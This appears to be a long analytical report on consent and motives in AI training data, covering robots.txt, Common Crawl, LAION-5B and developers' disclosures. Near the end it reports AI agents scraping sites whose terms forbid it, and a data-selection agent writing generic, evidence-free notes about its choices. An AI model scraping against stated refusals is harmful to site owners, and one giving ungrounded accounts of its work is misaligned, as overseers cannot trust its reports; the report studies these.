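### Fan fiction as a hard case

Fan fiction consists of stories that fans write about characters from existing books, films and games. Archive of Our Own, a non-profit site, is probably the largest English-language collection. Anyone can read most of its stories without an account, but the writers generally use pen names and write for other fans.

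A story on this site may present an abusive relationship as a romance, while a tag above it warns readers about the abuse. If the extraction program drops the tag, the story looks like an endorsement of the abuse.

In 2023 fans noticed that Sudowrite, a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, knew the conventions of the "Omegaverse", a sexual genre that grew up in fan fiction. The model must have learned them from such stories or from pages about them, but we can't tell which from this alone. In 2025 someone uploaded about 12.6 million works from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own to Hugging Face as a dataset. The non-profit that runs the site complained, and Hugging Face disabled access.

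Fan writers usually name the original work and don't sell their stories, which weakens the argument that they have no right to object because they borrow other people's characters without asking. That argument also concerns only copyright. A teenager who writes about being gay under a pen name may care much more about who reads the story than about who owns the characters.

### The argument from public availability

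The case for using such pages without asking has roughly four premises:

1. The page was open to everyone.
2. By leaving it open, the author accepted that anyone might read it.
3. A program that copies the page does nothing that a reader couldn't do.
4. Learning from a text takes nothing from its author.

Material used as training data is sometimes not public, or is public only because someone other than the person it concerns released it. In 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine found photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 for her medical file, and she never published them.

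boyd and Crawford's example of the person in the park counts against the second premise, because being in public differs from being public, or seeking attention. Researchers, they write, are "rarely in a user's imagined audience". The same is true of AI developers, especially for pages written before large language models existed. The distinction doesn't help the author of a press release or a government report, however, since those authors want as many readers as possible.

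The third premise doesn't account for scale or time. A passer-by who overhears a conversation in a park does nothing wrong, but most people would object to a machine that recorded every conversation there for ten years. A corpus can also keep a page long after its author has deleted it.

As for the fourth, a model can repeat a text or compete with its author. The Apertus developers tried to prevent repetition by changing the training objective to

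$$L = \sum_i g_i \log P(u_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

where $g_i$ is 0 for about one token in 50 and 1 for the rest. The model gets no practice at predicting the skipped tokens, so it tends to depart from the original when it reaches one. The Swiss National AI Institute writes that this prevents the model from memorising passages of more than 50 tokens word for word. It does nothing about competition, because a model can write a similar story without copying a sentence.

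The argument therefore works well for a product manual and badly for Lapine's photographs. Fan fiction falls in between, mostly because of the second premise.

### Research, practicality and the law

A defender of web scraping can appeal to the benefits of research instead of the data's public availability. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl, and warns that sites which block its crawler to keep out AI companies also keep out academics. These benefits are a good reason to protect the archive, but they do less to justify letting a company build a commercial product from it.

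Asking everyone for consent is impractical, as boyd and Crawford concede in the case of tweets. US rules on research with human subjects let an ethics board waive consent when getting it is impractical, but only if the board also finds, among other things, that the risk is minimal and that the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare. These rules don't generally bind AI companies, but they show that impracticality alone isn't enough to justify going without consent.

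Honouring a refusal is also easier than asking permission. Some developers do without most of the disputed material. The Common Pile (2025) introduced a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it performed about as well as Llama 2 at the same size. They performed far below GPT-6 Astra, so nobody has shown that such text is enough for a leading model.

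Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. A separate exception covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. US law has no equivalent opt-out, and the judge in the case over Anthropic's use of books found that the training itself was fair use.

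Countries differ on what counts as a refusal. Lawenda explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) that German law requires a machine-readable form for works online, while the Slovak text requires no particular form. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, for copying a picture from an agency's website whose terms banned automated programs. He lost twice, and the appeal court said it was disputed whether a ban in ordinary language is machine-readable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not decided the case by October 2026.

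These exceptions determine at most whether copying is legal under copyright law. They give no say to someone who merely appears in a text or picture, because that person usually isn't the rightsholder.

### How robots.txt works

The usual way to refuse is a robots.txt file, a format that dates from 1994. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
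Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

Under the first rule, OpenAI's training crawler should avoid the whole site. Under the second, every other crawler should avoid only the search pages. A crawler is supposed to read the file first and follow the rules that name it, or the general rules if none do. But Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, points out that compliance is voluntary and the file doesn't control access.

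As an instrument of consent, it has three main weaknesses.

A site's operator controls its robots.txt file, so fan writers and novelists can't edit the file on an archive or newspaper site that carries their work. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that they wanted tools like robots.txt but often didn't know about it or couldn't change the file on their own sites.

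**Blocking a crawler doesn't affect earlier crawls.** OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so no site could have blocked it by name before then. A site that blocks it today doesn't remove its pages from copies that others made in 2015.

A robots.txt file lists crawlers by name, so a site owner who wants to refuse all AI training but stay in search results has to know every AI crawler's name and keep up with new ones. Longpre and colleagues found that, among sites that barred at least one of the organisations they studied, 91.5 percent barred OpenAI but only 52.2 percent barred Meta. They also found that 4.5 percent of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not Anthropic's real crawler, ClaudeBot. Anthropic said the other two names weren't its own.

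The most consequential omission from sites' block lists may be CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Lawenda found that among sites that block AI crawlers by name, the share that also block CCBot ranges from 18 percent in Hungary to 53 percent in Poland. The other sites' pages can still reach AI developers through Common Crawl's archive, unless the developers apply the sites' refusals of other crawlers to the archive too.

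The file also can't specify what a crawler may do with a page. *terms.txt* (2026) adds that the file can't set a price or verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. Some newer signals specify the use instead of the crawler. For example, "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" refuses training but not search. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends thirteen such methods to publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for replacing opt-outs with permissions that people can grant for particular uses.

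### The 2024 audit

For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used old copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to see how the rules had changed since 2016.

In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in these corpora came from sites that fully barred at least one of the organisations' crawlers. By April 2024, that share had risen to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year.

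These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only one crawler. The largest sources in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of their tokens, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 percent and Meta's from 4.1 percent. The estimate that terms of service restrict about 45 percent of C4 is also very uncertain, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way in the audit's own table.

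### Who refuses in 2026

In the newest large measurement, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites, both popular and ordinary, in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that refused AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. These figures don't show that refusals have fallen since 2024, because the earlier audit counted tokens and many of its sites were very large. Sites on a list of popular domains refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as the others.

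Lawenda also matched each file to the templates that web platforms use, to find out who had made the decision. In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of refusals came from one e-commerce platform, Shoptet, which had added a line against AI training to its shops' files in August or September 2026. Without those refusals, the Czech refusal rate would be 0.84 percent.

Whether a site refused depended heavily on its platform's default setting. On platforms that refused by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites refused. Where owners had to switch refusal on, at most 2.1 percent did. On these platforms, whether a site refuses is therefore weak evidence of what its owner wants.

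The lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which leaves out most sites that block its crawler. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. In that sample, 4.30 percent of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94 percent on the Slovak list.

Robots.txt also misses many refusals that site owners put in writing. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, compared the two for 1,895 popular, mostly English-language sites:

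| | robots.txt forbids scraping | robots.txt doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service forbid scraping | 501 | 1,024 |
| Terms of service don't | 101 | 269 |

Imperial and colleagues found that two-thirds of the sites whose terms forbid scraping don't prohibit it in robots.txt. They left out sites with conditional rules, so actual practice is more varied. Terms that forbid scraping in general may also predate AI training. Still, a developer who checks only robots.txt will collect data from many sites whose terms forbid it.

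### Do crawlers comply?

The evidence on large developers' training crawlers is fairly reassuring. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed robots.txt. Bots in general have a worse record. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) watched 130 bots on 36 websites for 40 days and found that they complied less as the rules became stricter.

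More recent tests mostly concern programs that fetch a page when a chatbot's user asks a question. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages on two test sites between September and November 2026. Anthropic's program read robots.txt before nearly all its visits, while those of OpenAI and xAI never requested it. OpenAI says the rules may not apply because a person started the request. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour the file. However, the test sites allowed every visitor, so the experiment tested whether the programs read the rules, not whether they would obey a ban.

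Refusing consent after a page has been collected doesn't help much with chatbots either. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, gave each visiting bot a differently worded page, then asked 18 chatbots about the pages to see which version appeared in their answers. Once a search engine or chatbot company had stored a page, banning bots in robots.txt and taking the site offline were both largely ineffective.

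Users can also get around a site's ban on scraping by having an AI agent do it. Imperial and colleagues told six agents to scrape sites that forbid it. With no mention of the rules, five almost always complied, and the sixth declined 11 percent of the time. The agents used models from early 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

### Common Crawl and paywalled news

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive contained large numbers of articles from newspapers that charge readers. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser, where a program hides it from anyone who hasn't subscribed. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that program, so it stores the full text.

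Reisner also reported that publishers had asked Common Crawl to delete their articles, and that it had told some of them removal was under way. But he found no sign that anyone had changed the archive's content files since 2016, and the search tool on Common Crawl's website wrongly showed no results for some publishers. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told him that the file format isn't designed for deletion.

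Common Crawl replied in a blog post that it doesn't log in to sites or go behind paywalls, that it collects only publicly accessible pages, and that it hadn't misled publishers. Its claim about logins and paywalls is compatible with Reisner's account. The crawler didn't have to bypass any restriction, because the newspaper's server sent the article to anyone who requested it, but ordinary readers still couldn't see it. "Publicly accessible" can mean that a server sends a page to anyone or that ordinary readers can see it, and the argument from public availability needs the second meaning. A publisher can prevent this by checking for a subscription before it sends the text, though that doesn't remove older copies. The reply is much less convincing on deletion, since a publisher who asks for removal presumably wants the articles gone from the files that developers download.

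### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, which LAION drew from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel could search the dataset because LAION had published the links along with a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He started with high-scoring entries and used hash-matching to look for known abuse images. Child protection organisations then checked the results so he didn't have to view the images himself. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

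LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, but copies of the original were already in circulation. The dataset's openness made the discovery possible but also helped spread the links. A closed corpus with the same images would spread no links, but outsiders couldn't find the problem or tell whether the developer had fixed it.

The case also shows the limits of any opt-out. The children in these pictures never consented, and no website that hosts such images will refuse crawlers on their behalf, so only a check by the curator can protect them.

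### What the running cases disclose about consent

OpenAI writes that GPTBot is "designed to respect" robots.txt and isn't designed to get around paywalls. OpenAI also takes steps to apply refusals of GPTBot to public web datasets, which matters because a site may have barred GPTBot but not CCBot. It doesn't explain whether a refusal from 2024 removes pages collected in 2015. Its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, so the answer could make a large difference to the first ten years of data.

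Anthropic writes that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate", but doesn't say when doing so would be inappropriate. The form also has a question about opt-outs in third-party datasets, but Anthropic's answer covers only its own crawler. An article ClaudeBot would have skipped because of a ban or a paywall could still have entered the corpus through Common Crawl.

The developers of Apertus went furthest, by applying the refusals of January 2025 to all their web data back to 2013. According to slides from CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, this removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the rest.

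That date is a weakness for version 1.5, whose data runs to April 2026. A site that barred GPTBot in the summer of 2025 but still let in CCBot could therefore be in the corpus. The institute mentions this kind of filtering for only two image datasets and no audio datasets, although one audio dataset draws on podcasts and YouTube. The institute says it used only datasets with permissive licences, but a licence from the compilers of a web dataset doesn't mean that the people who wrote the pages gave permission.

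One of the image datasets contains 12 million pictures selected from LAION. In the field on illegal content, the institute describes a filter for toxic text, but for images it mentions only routine steps such as removing duplicates and converting formats. A reader can't tell from this whether anyone compared the selection with LAION's cleaned release.

The form has two questions about user data, and it's easy to misread the answers:

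| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the provider train on interactions with this model? | No | Yes | No |
| Did it train on interactions with its other products or services? | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI explains under the second question that it may use interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Someone who read only the first row, where the answer is "no", might think that OpenAI doesn't train on people's conversations. OpenAI dated the summary one day before the model's release, when the public hadn't yet talked to it, so the "no" isn't surprising. OpenAI also says that its disclosures about types of data cover later releases of the model, for which the "no" could become outdated.

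Anthropic also completed its form before the public could use the model, yet it answered "yes" to the first question. This is probably because it may train on its employees' use of internal versions, which it mentions in the same section. The two companies may have read the question differently.

Their conditions differ too. OpenAI may use a person's conversations unless that person opts out. Anthropic uses them if someone sends feedback or "otherwise chooses to allow" it. This sounds more like consent, although the switch was already set to "on" when Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, and Lawenda's figures show how much a default can matter. Neither arrangement gives a choice to other people whose words appear in a conversation. A user who pastes in a friend's letter decides for the friend as well.

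| Part of the question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which details each document keeps | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |
| Whether its own crawler obeys robots.txt | Stated; inferred from outside tests | Stated in part; inferred from outside tests | Unanswered |
| Opt-outs applied to Common Crawl pages | Stated | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |
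| Opt-outs applied to older pages | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |
| Use of conversations with users | Stated (yes) | Stated (yes) | Stated (no) |
| Whether the writers of web pages agreed | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |

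## Why curators chose as they did

The question about purpose is the hardest of the eight to answer. The other questions mostly concern a corpus and its sources, while this one concerns the people who made it. Asking why they made a choice can also mean four different things:

- Purpose: what the curators say the corpus is for.
- Reason: what led them to a particular decision, such as removing every page that contains certain words.
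- Incentive: what their organisation stood to gain or lose.
- Effect: what the decision did, whether or not anyone intended it.

Researchers at Google built C4 to train a language model called T5, and they used a public list of "dirty" words as its block list. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) quotes an anonymous member of the team, who explained that they wanted to remove pornography without having to define it. They left the list unchanged because editing it would have meant adding "our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad".

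Google's incentives favored the same choices. The company never wanted to be seen saying that some web content was better than other content. Its lawyers let the team publish instructions for rebuilding the corpus, but not the corpus itself.

Judging the filter requires knowing both its effect and the team's reason for using it. It removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and of harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, but nothing in the interview suggests that the team was trying to silence those groups. The interviewee called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" even for removing pornography. Shutterstock, a stock photo company, had compiled its word list to keep certain words out of search suggestions, where blocking a word by mistake does little harm.

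### What each kind of evidence can prove

The purpose section of a datasheet shows only what the curators were willing to declare. Readers can compare the declared purpose with the curators' choices, but curators have reasons to leave out anything awkward. Zamir, who worked on two computer vision datasets, told Orr and Crawford that when authors admit a dataset's limitations, reviewers copy those limitations into their reasons for rejecting the paper.

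Published experiments are better evidence of why curators made a decision. FineWeb-Edu's developers kept the threshold that gave the best average on their benchmarks, so readers know which tests they tuned the filter to improve. Someone with enough GPUs could repeat the comparison and confirm that the threshold raises the scores. That wouldn't prove that the team chose the threshold because of the scores, since a team can also run experiments to justify a choice it has already made. It also wouldn't explain why the team picked those benchmarks.

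Some of the reasons curators have published for including data have nothing to do with its quality. BigScience, an international project that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, included filtered Common Crawl text because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models. In a report for Mozilla, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) treats this as a sign of how much Common Crawl had shaped developers' expectations of a model.

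Interviews can reveal reasons that nobody wrote down, but people forget, and they tend to describe their own decisions favourably. The C4 interviewee is more believable because they criticised the team's filter.

Curators' funding is evidence of their incentives, but it doesn't establish why they chose the data they did. For example, a company that sells a coding assistant has an obvious incentive to train on a lot of code. But the non-profit developers of Olmo 3 also chose to repeat the code in their training data, so commercial pressure isn't needed to explain such a choice.

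Court records can be the best evidence of curators' motives, because they may include messages that employees didn't expect outsiders to read. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge wrote that the company had preferred pirated books in order to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog", a motive few companies would state in a datasheet. However, a lawsuit covers only the choices in dispute, and this one reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic filters web pages.

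### Interviews with 18 dataset creators

Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators by video call between July and September 2022, for about an hour each. They started from the most cited datasets and found participants through personal contacts and referrals. The datasets included Common Crawl, C4 and LAION-5B, and much smaller collections such as film ratings and videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. The themes of scale, resources, shortcuts and accountability came up in every interview.

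Many creators saw scale as the natural starting point. McAuley, who collected Amazon reviews, asked what the biggest possible dataset of that kind would be. Money and time limited what creators could do. The IKEA team wanted a balance of men and women but ended up with too many men because it couldn't afford to discard recordings it had already made.

Creators also relied on other people's judgement. The TweetEval team didn't check the datasets in its tweet-based benchmark for bias because most had already been published. Responsibility was also often unclear. Nine people worked on T5, and the C4 interviewee said that none was "the dataset person". McAuley called privacy and consent real concerns, but said that if his team had thought harder about them, "maybe we never would have done this in the first place".

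Orr and Crawford conclude that datasets reflect personal judgements and trade-offs. Their evidence supports this, but they don't report how many creators held each view, and they say that their sample isn't representative. Two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and all took place before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people were arguing about training data. Knowing Machines, the research project behind the study, explains that the participants had designed the datasets and usually written the papers about them. Crowdworkers who labelled the data might have described the same decisions differently.

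### Interviews with 30 curators of fair datasets

Between November 2023 and March 2024, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset meant to be fair (*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, 2024). Participants defined "fair" for themselves, and their definitions covered who appears in the data, how curators treat the people who supply and label it, and whether others can use it.

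Even these curators often fell short of their aims. One looked for images from the Middle East and Africa but found mostly pictures from India, Japan and the United States. Another struggled to find medical experts to label radiology data, even at $75 to $100 an hour. A third spent two years downloading files by hand because the source didn't allow scraping.

Zhao and colleagues sort the obstacles curators face by the stage of work at which they arise and by their source, which ranges from the individual curator's perspective to politics and society. Several come from incentives. Participants in their study said that machine learning researchers get little credit for datasets and that funders rarely pay to maintain them. One described arguing with clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1 percent of their customers.

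Sony Research funded the study, and several of its authors worked at Sony AI. Most participants were in North America or Europe. All the participants had tried to make a fair dataset, so the study can't show how common such efforts are. Unlike many of Orr and Crawford's interviewees, the participants are anonymous, so readers can't compare what they said with the datasets they made.

Together, the studies suggest that an unbalanced dataset is weak evidence of what its makers wanted. Let $c$ be the choice that outsiders see, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be two possible motives. Then

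$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid c)}{P(M_2 \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid M_1)}{P(c \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

A gap in a dataset is stronger evidence that its curators didn't care about balance if they had the money to fill it. As an invented example, say 80 percent of teams that don't care about balance produce a mostly male dataset, whatever their budget. If 60 percent of poorly funded teams that do care also produce one, then seeing such a dataset from a poorly funded team multiplies the odds that the team didn't care by only about 1.3. If only 5 percent of well-funded teams that care produce one, then seeing it from a well-funded team multiplies those odds by 16.

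### How far the findings apply to commercial laboratories

Neither study provides much direct evidence about the developers of leading models. Employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk to Orr and Crawford. Zhao and colleagues did interview people in industry, but only those who had worked on fair datasets.

The findings about money probably apply least well to companies like Anthropic, which could spend many millions of dollars on printed books. A shortage of funds therefore explains a gap in its corpus less convincingly than one in the IKEA videos. But no company can buy text that nobody has written, so a critic first has to find out at which stage the material went missing.

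The difficulty of checking a huge corpus is probably the reason that applies best to DeepSeek as well as C4. The C4 interviewee said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit by hand, and DeepSeek's dataset, at 33 trillion tokens, is roughly 200 times the size of C4.

Legal departments probably matter at least as much now as they did in 2022, since AI companies face many more lawsuits. Some of Orr and Crawford's interviewees had to publish links to images instead of the images themselves. This lets people withdraw a picture by deleting it and also protects the company from liability, so we can't tell from the choice which motive mattered.

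Academic habits can also reach companies through datasets. McAuley said that Amazon employees often asked about his collection of reviews, and that they probably used it while waiting for permission to use the company's own data.

### What Common Crawl is for and what AI developers want from it

Gil Elbaz co-founded an advertising technology company, sold it to Google in 2003 and worked there until 2007, when he founded Common Crawl. He said he feared that Google would become "a monopoly of innovation", and this is commonly given as his reason for founding Common Crawl, but Baack notes that he was talking about Factual, a for-profit data company he started shortly afterwards. It's reasonable to assume that he had similar motives for Common Crawl, but the organisation's own statements are better evidence of its purpose. In 2008, Common Crawl promised on its website "a comprehensive crawl of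 the Internet" for innovation, education and research, according to the essay *Financing Common Crawl*.

This purpose explains why Common Crawl leaves so much unfiltered. In 2011 it argued that removing spam might be a mistake, since people who build spam filters need examples of spam. Its director later told Baack that it keeps hate speech because some researchers want to measure it. Common Crawl has since changed its mind about spam, partly because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler. The director also said that a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk. Common Crawl therefore selects for quality, though mainly by a site's incoming links rather than the content of its pages.

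Common Crawl keeps hate speech for researchers, but AI developers want text that a model can learn from without becoming abusive. Most of the developers in Baack's review didn't filter Common Crawl themselves but used versions that others had published. A developer who used C4 inherited Common Crawl's decision to keep hate speech and the Google team's decision to use a crude word list to remove pages, though neither group had that developer's product in mind.

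| What an AI developer might expect | What Common Crawl provides |
|---|---|
| Text that is safe for training | Largely unfiltered pages, including hate speech |
| A fair sample of the web | A sample that favours well-connected sites and English |
| Complete websites | Some pages from each site, partly to stay within US fair use law |
| Clear legal permission | A crawler that obeys robots.txt; users must judge the law for themselves |

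The bias towards English seems to come from a lack of resources rather than a preference. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that, with more time and money, he would first improve the range of languages and regions. The organisation had three employees when Baack collected his data in 2023. By 2026 it reported having about 18, and it had begun inviting speakers of other languages to suggest sites. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists a dataset "representative of the open web" among the organisation's values. As the staff grows, a lack of resources becomes a weaker explanation for the remaining gaps.

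Critics also point to Common Crawl's funding. *Financing Common Crawl* uses tax filings to show that Elbaz's foundation gave about $4 million up to 2022 and Microsoft gave $155,000. These were the only contributions, and they averaged about $260,000 a year. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023.

Skrenta (2025) writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the donations from AI companies are a small fraction of what Common Crawl needs, and that no donor controls what it collects, publishes or removes. He has said elsewhere that running it costs "millions of dollars". The two donations would have covered a tenth of a year's costs if that meant $5 million a year, or a quarter if it meant $2 million.

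The 2023 donations can't explain Common Crawl's decision to leave pages largely unfiltered, which it defended in 2011, or its method of ranking sites, which is also older than the donations. They could have influenced later decisions, such as how it responds to publishers who want their articles deleted, but no public evidence shows that they did.

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the letter accuses Common Crawl of knowingly helping AI companies to build competing products. Training language models can't have been Elbaz's purpose in 2007, but the claim that Common Crawl knowingly helped AI companies is much easier to support than a claim that it set out to help them. Its overview page now displays the share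 of language models trained on its data as one of four headline figures, so it can no longer present AI companies' use of the archive as an accident, though it can consistently say that the archive is for everyone, including them.

Another trade body, the News/Media Alliance, wants Common Crawl's terms to prohibit AI uses. This would narrow Common Crawl's stated purpose but might not change much in practice. Common Crawl's engineer told Orr and Crawford that the organization has "no practical way to enforce our terms of use".

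### Declared aims and actual choices

With recent open corpora, readers can compare what curators said they wanted with what they did. The Common Pile's developers wanted to find out whether public-domain and openly licensed text is enough to train a good language model. The French company Pleias led the development of Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens, with a similar legal aim but more emphasis on covering many languages. The developers of Apertus wanted to build an open, multilingual model while respecting opt-outs.

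| Corpus | Choice that fits the aim | Choice or effect that fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | Excludes licences that forbid commercial use | Omits most recent novels and journalism |
| Common Corpus | Uses many old books and newspapers, whose copyright has expired | Includes scanning errors and outdated views |
| Apertus | Applies refusals to pages collected years earlier | Gives languages that are rare online little text; uses opt-outs from January 2025 for newer data |

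The drawbacks of the Common Pile and Common Corpus follow from their legal aims, so they aren't evidence that the curators were insincere. Pleias even built a classifier to find toxic passages in historical text. It's a company, and some customers will pay for a model with fewer legal risks, so it has a commercial incentive to pursue its declared purpose. This makes it hard to tell whether the incentive or the purpose matters more, but a reader who only wants lawfully reusable text may not need to know.

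What curators sacrifice is better evidence of their aims than a sentence in a paper's introduction. The Apertus developers gave up part of their data to respect opt-outs, although losing it could have made their model worse. Their commitment to less common languages is harder to judge, because letting the amount of text in each language follow the web requires little sacrifice.

### Do motives matter?

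One objection is that motives don't matter if the contents of a corpus are known. Training uses only the data, so two identical corpora will produce equivalent models even if one team wanted to help the public and the other wanted to make money. The objection is right for questions such as how much Breton a corpus contains, which a reader should answer by counting the documents rather than relying on the mission statement.

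But knowing what is in a dataset isn't enough to predict what its curators will do next. Suppose two teams leave out Breton, one because it couldn't afford to collect any and the other because including it lowered the average benchmark score. A grant might persuade the first team to add Breton, while the second would need a different benchmark. Motives also affect blame, and sometimes damages. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each work if the copyright infringement was wilful, but normally no more than $30,000 otherwise. And the public doesn't know what is in the training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so the objection doesn't yet apply to them.

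A sceptic could also say that documents can never reveal motives, since people write them to make a good impression. This is true of private wishes, because neither a datasheet nor an interview can prove that a curator sincerely cared about fairness.

The reason for a decision is easier to establish, because a team usually leaves some record of how it decided. FineWeb's developers published their failed attempt to remove duplicates across all the releases of Common Crawl, along with the test results that led them to change the method. They would have had little reason to invent a failure. Records like these show which alternatives a team tried, what it measured and what it knew about the effects, which is enough to judge most decisions without guessing at anyone's character.

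### When an AI agent selects the data

An agent that selects training data can leave a more complete record than most people do. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the system saved every selection program, every list of chosen examples and every score. The agent also wrote a note in each round with its hypothesis, evidence and next step.

The notes were the least reliable part of the record. Many gave generic goals, such as increasing diversity or filtering out low-quality examples, without linking them to any evidence. Kang and colleagues call this "vibe optimization". They had an AI model assess the rounds, and it judged only six of the ten rounds in one Claude Code session to be based on concrete evidence.

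The scores may explain the agent's decisions in that session more simply. It kept every change that beat the previous best score and discarded the rest. The last change it kept raised the score from 33.70 to 33.74. Scores for random selections of the same size had a standard deviation of 0.3, so this improvement could easily have been luck, and there may be nothing about the last mixture that explains its higher score.

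The question of purpose still applies, but mainly to the people who set the agent's task and chose its benchmarks. The agent had no employer to please or paper to publish, but its benchmark score worked much like an incentive. If a company used such an agent, the most informative documents would be the instructions and the tests, followed by the record of which data the agent kept, and lastly the agent's own account of its reasons.

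### What the laws require and what developers answer

The European Commission asks AI providers to state the purpose of their crawlers, but not the purpose of the training corpus. The answers are nearly circular. OpenAI writes that GPTBot collects content that may be used to train its models and make them "more useful and safe", and Anthropic writes that ClaudeBot collects content that could contribute to training.

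The companies reveal a little more in other fields. OpenAI writes that its corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", a goal that would suit almost any general model. It is more specific about data from professionals, saying it had them create examples of real-world office and professional work to make its models better at such tasks. Anthropic writes that its sources "deliberately" include a diverse range of languages, but it doesn't explain why it chose them or what it wanted the rest of the corpus to achieve.

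California's AB 2013 requires developers to state the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning. Mondaq's *Countdown to 2026* points out that describing the purpose of any synthetic data is optional.

*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their disclosures to cover each required item without revealing details of any dataset. An answer that general can satisfy the law without explaining any particular decision. For example, a developer could write that text helps a language model learn language, which is true of every text corpus.

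Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* suggests that, on a less charitable reading, the company was "phoning it in". But a document's style is weak evidence of how much care went into it, and no evidence of why Anthropic chose its data.

| Part of the question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the corpus | Stated in general terms | Stated in part | Stated |
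| Reasons for particular filters | Unanswered | Unanswered | Stated in part |
| Tests that guided the selection | Unanswered | Unanswered | Stated for some source datasets |
| Incentives of the developer | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Effect of the filters on the corpus | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |

Even for Apertus, outsiders know only the developers' "stated" purpose. They can check whether the developers' choices fit it, but not whether it was the real reason for those choices.
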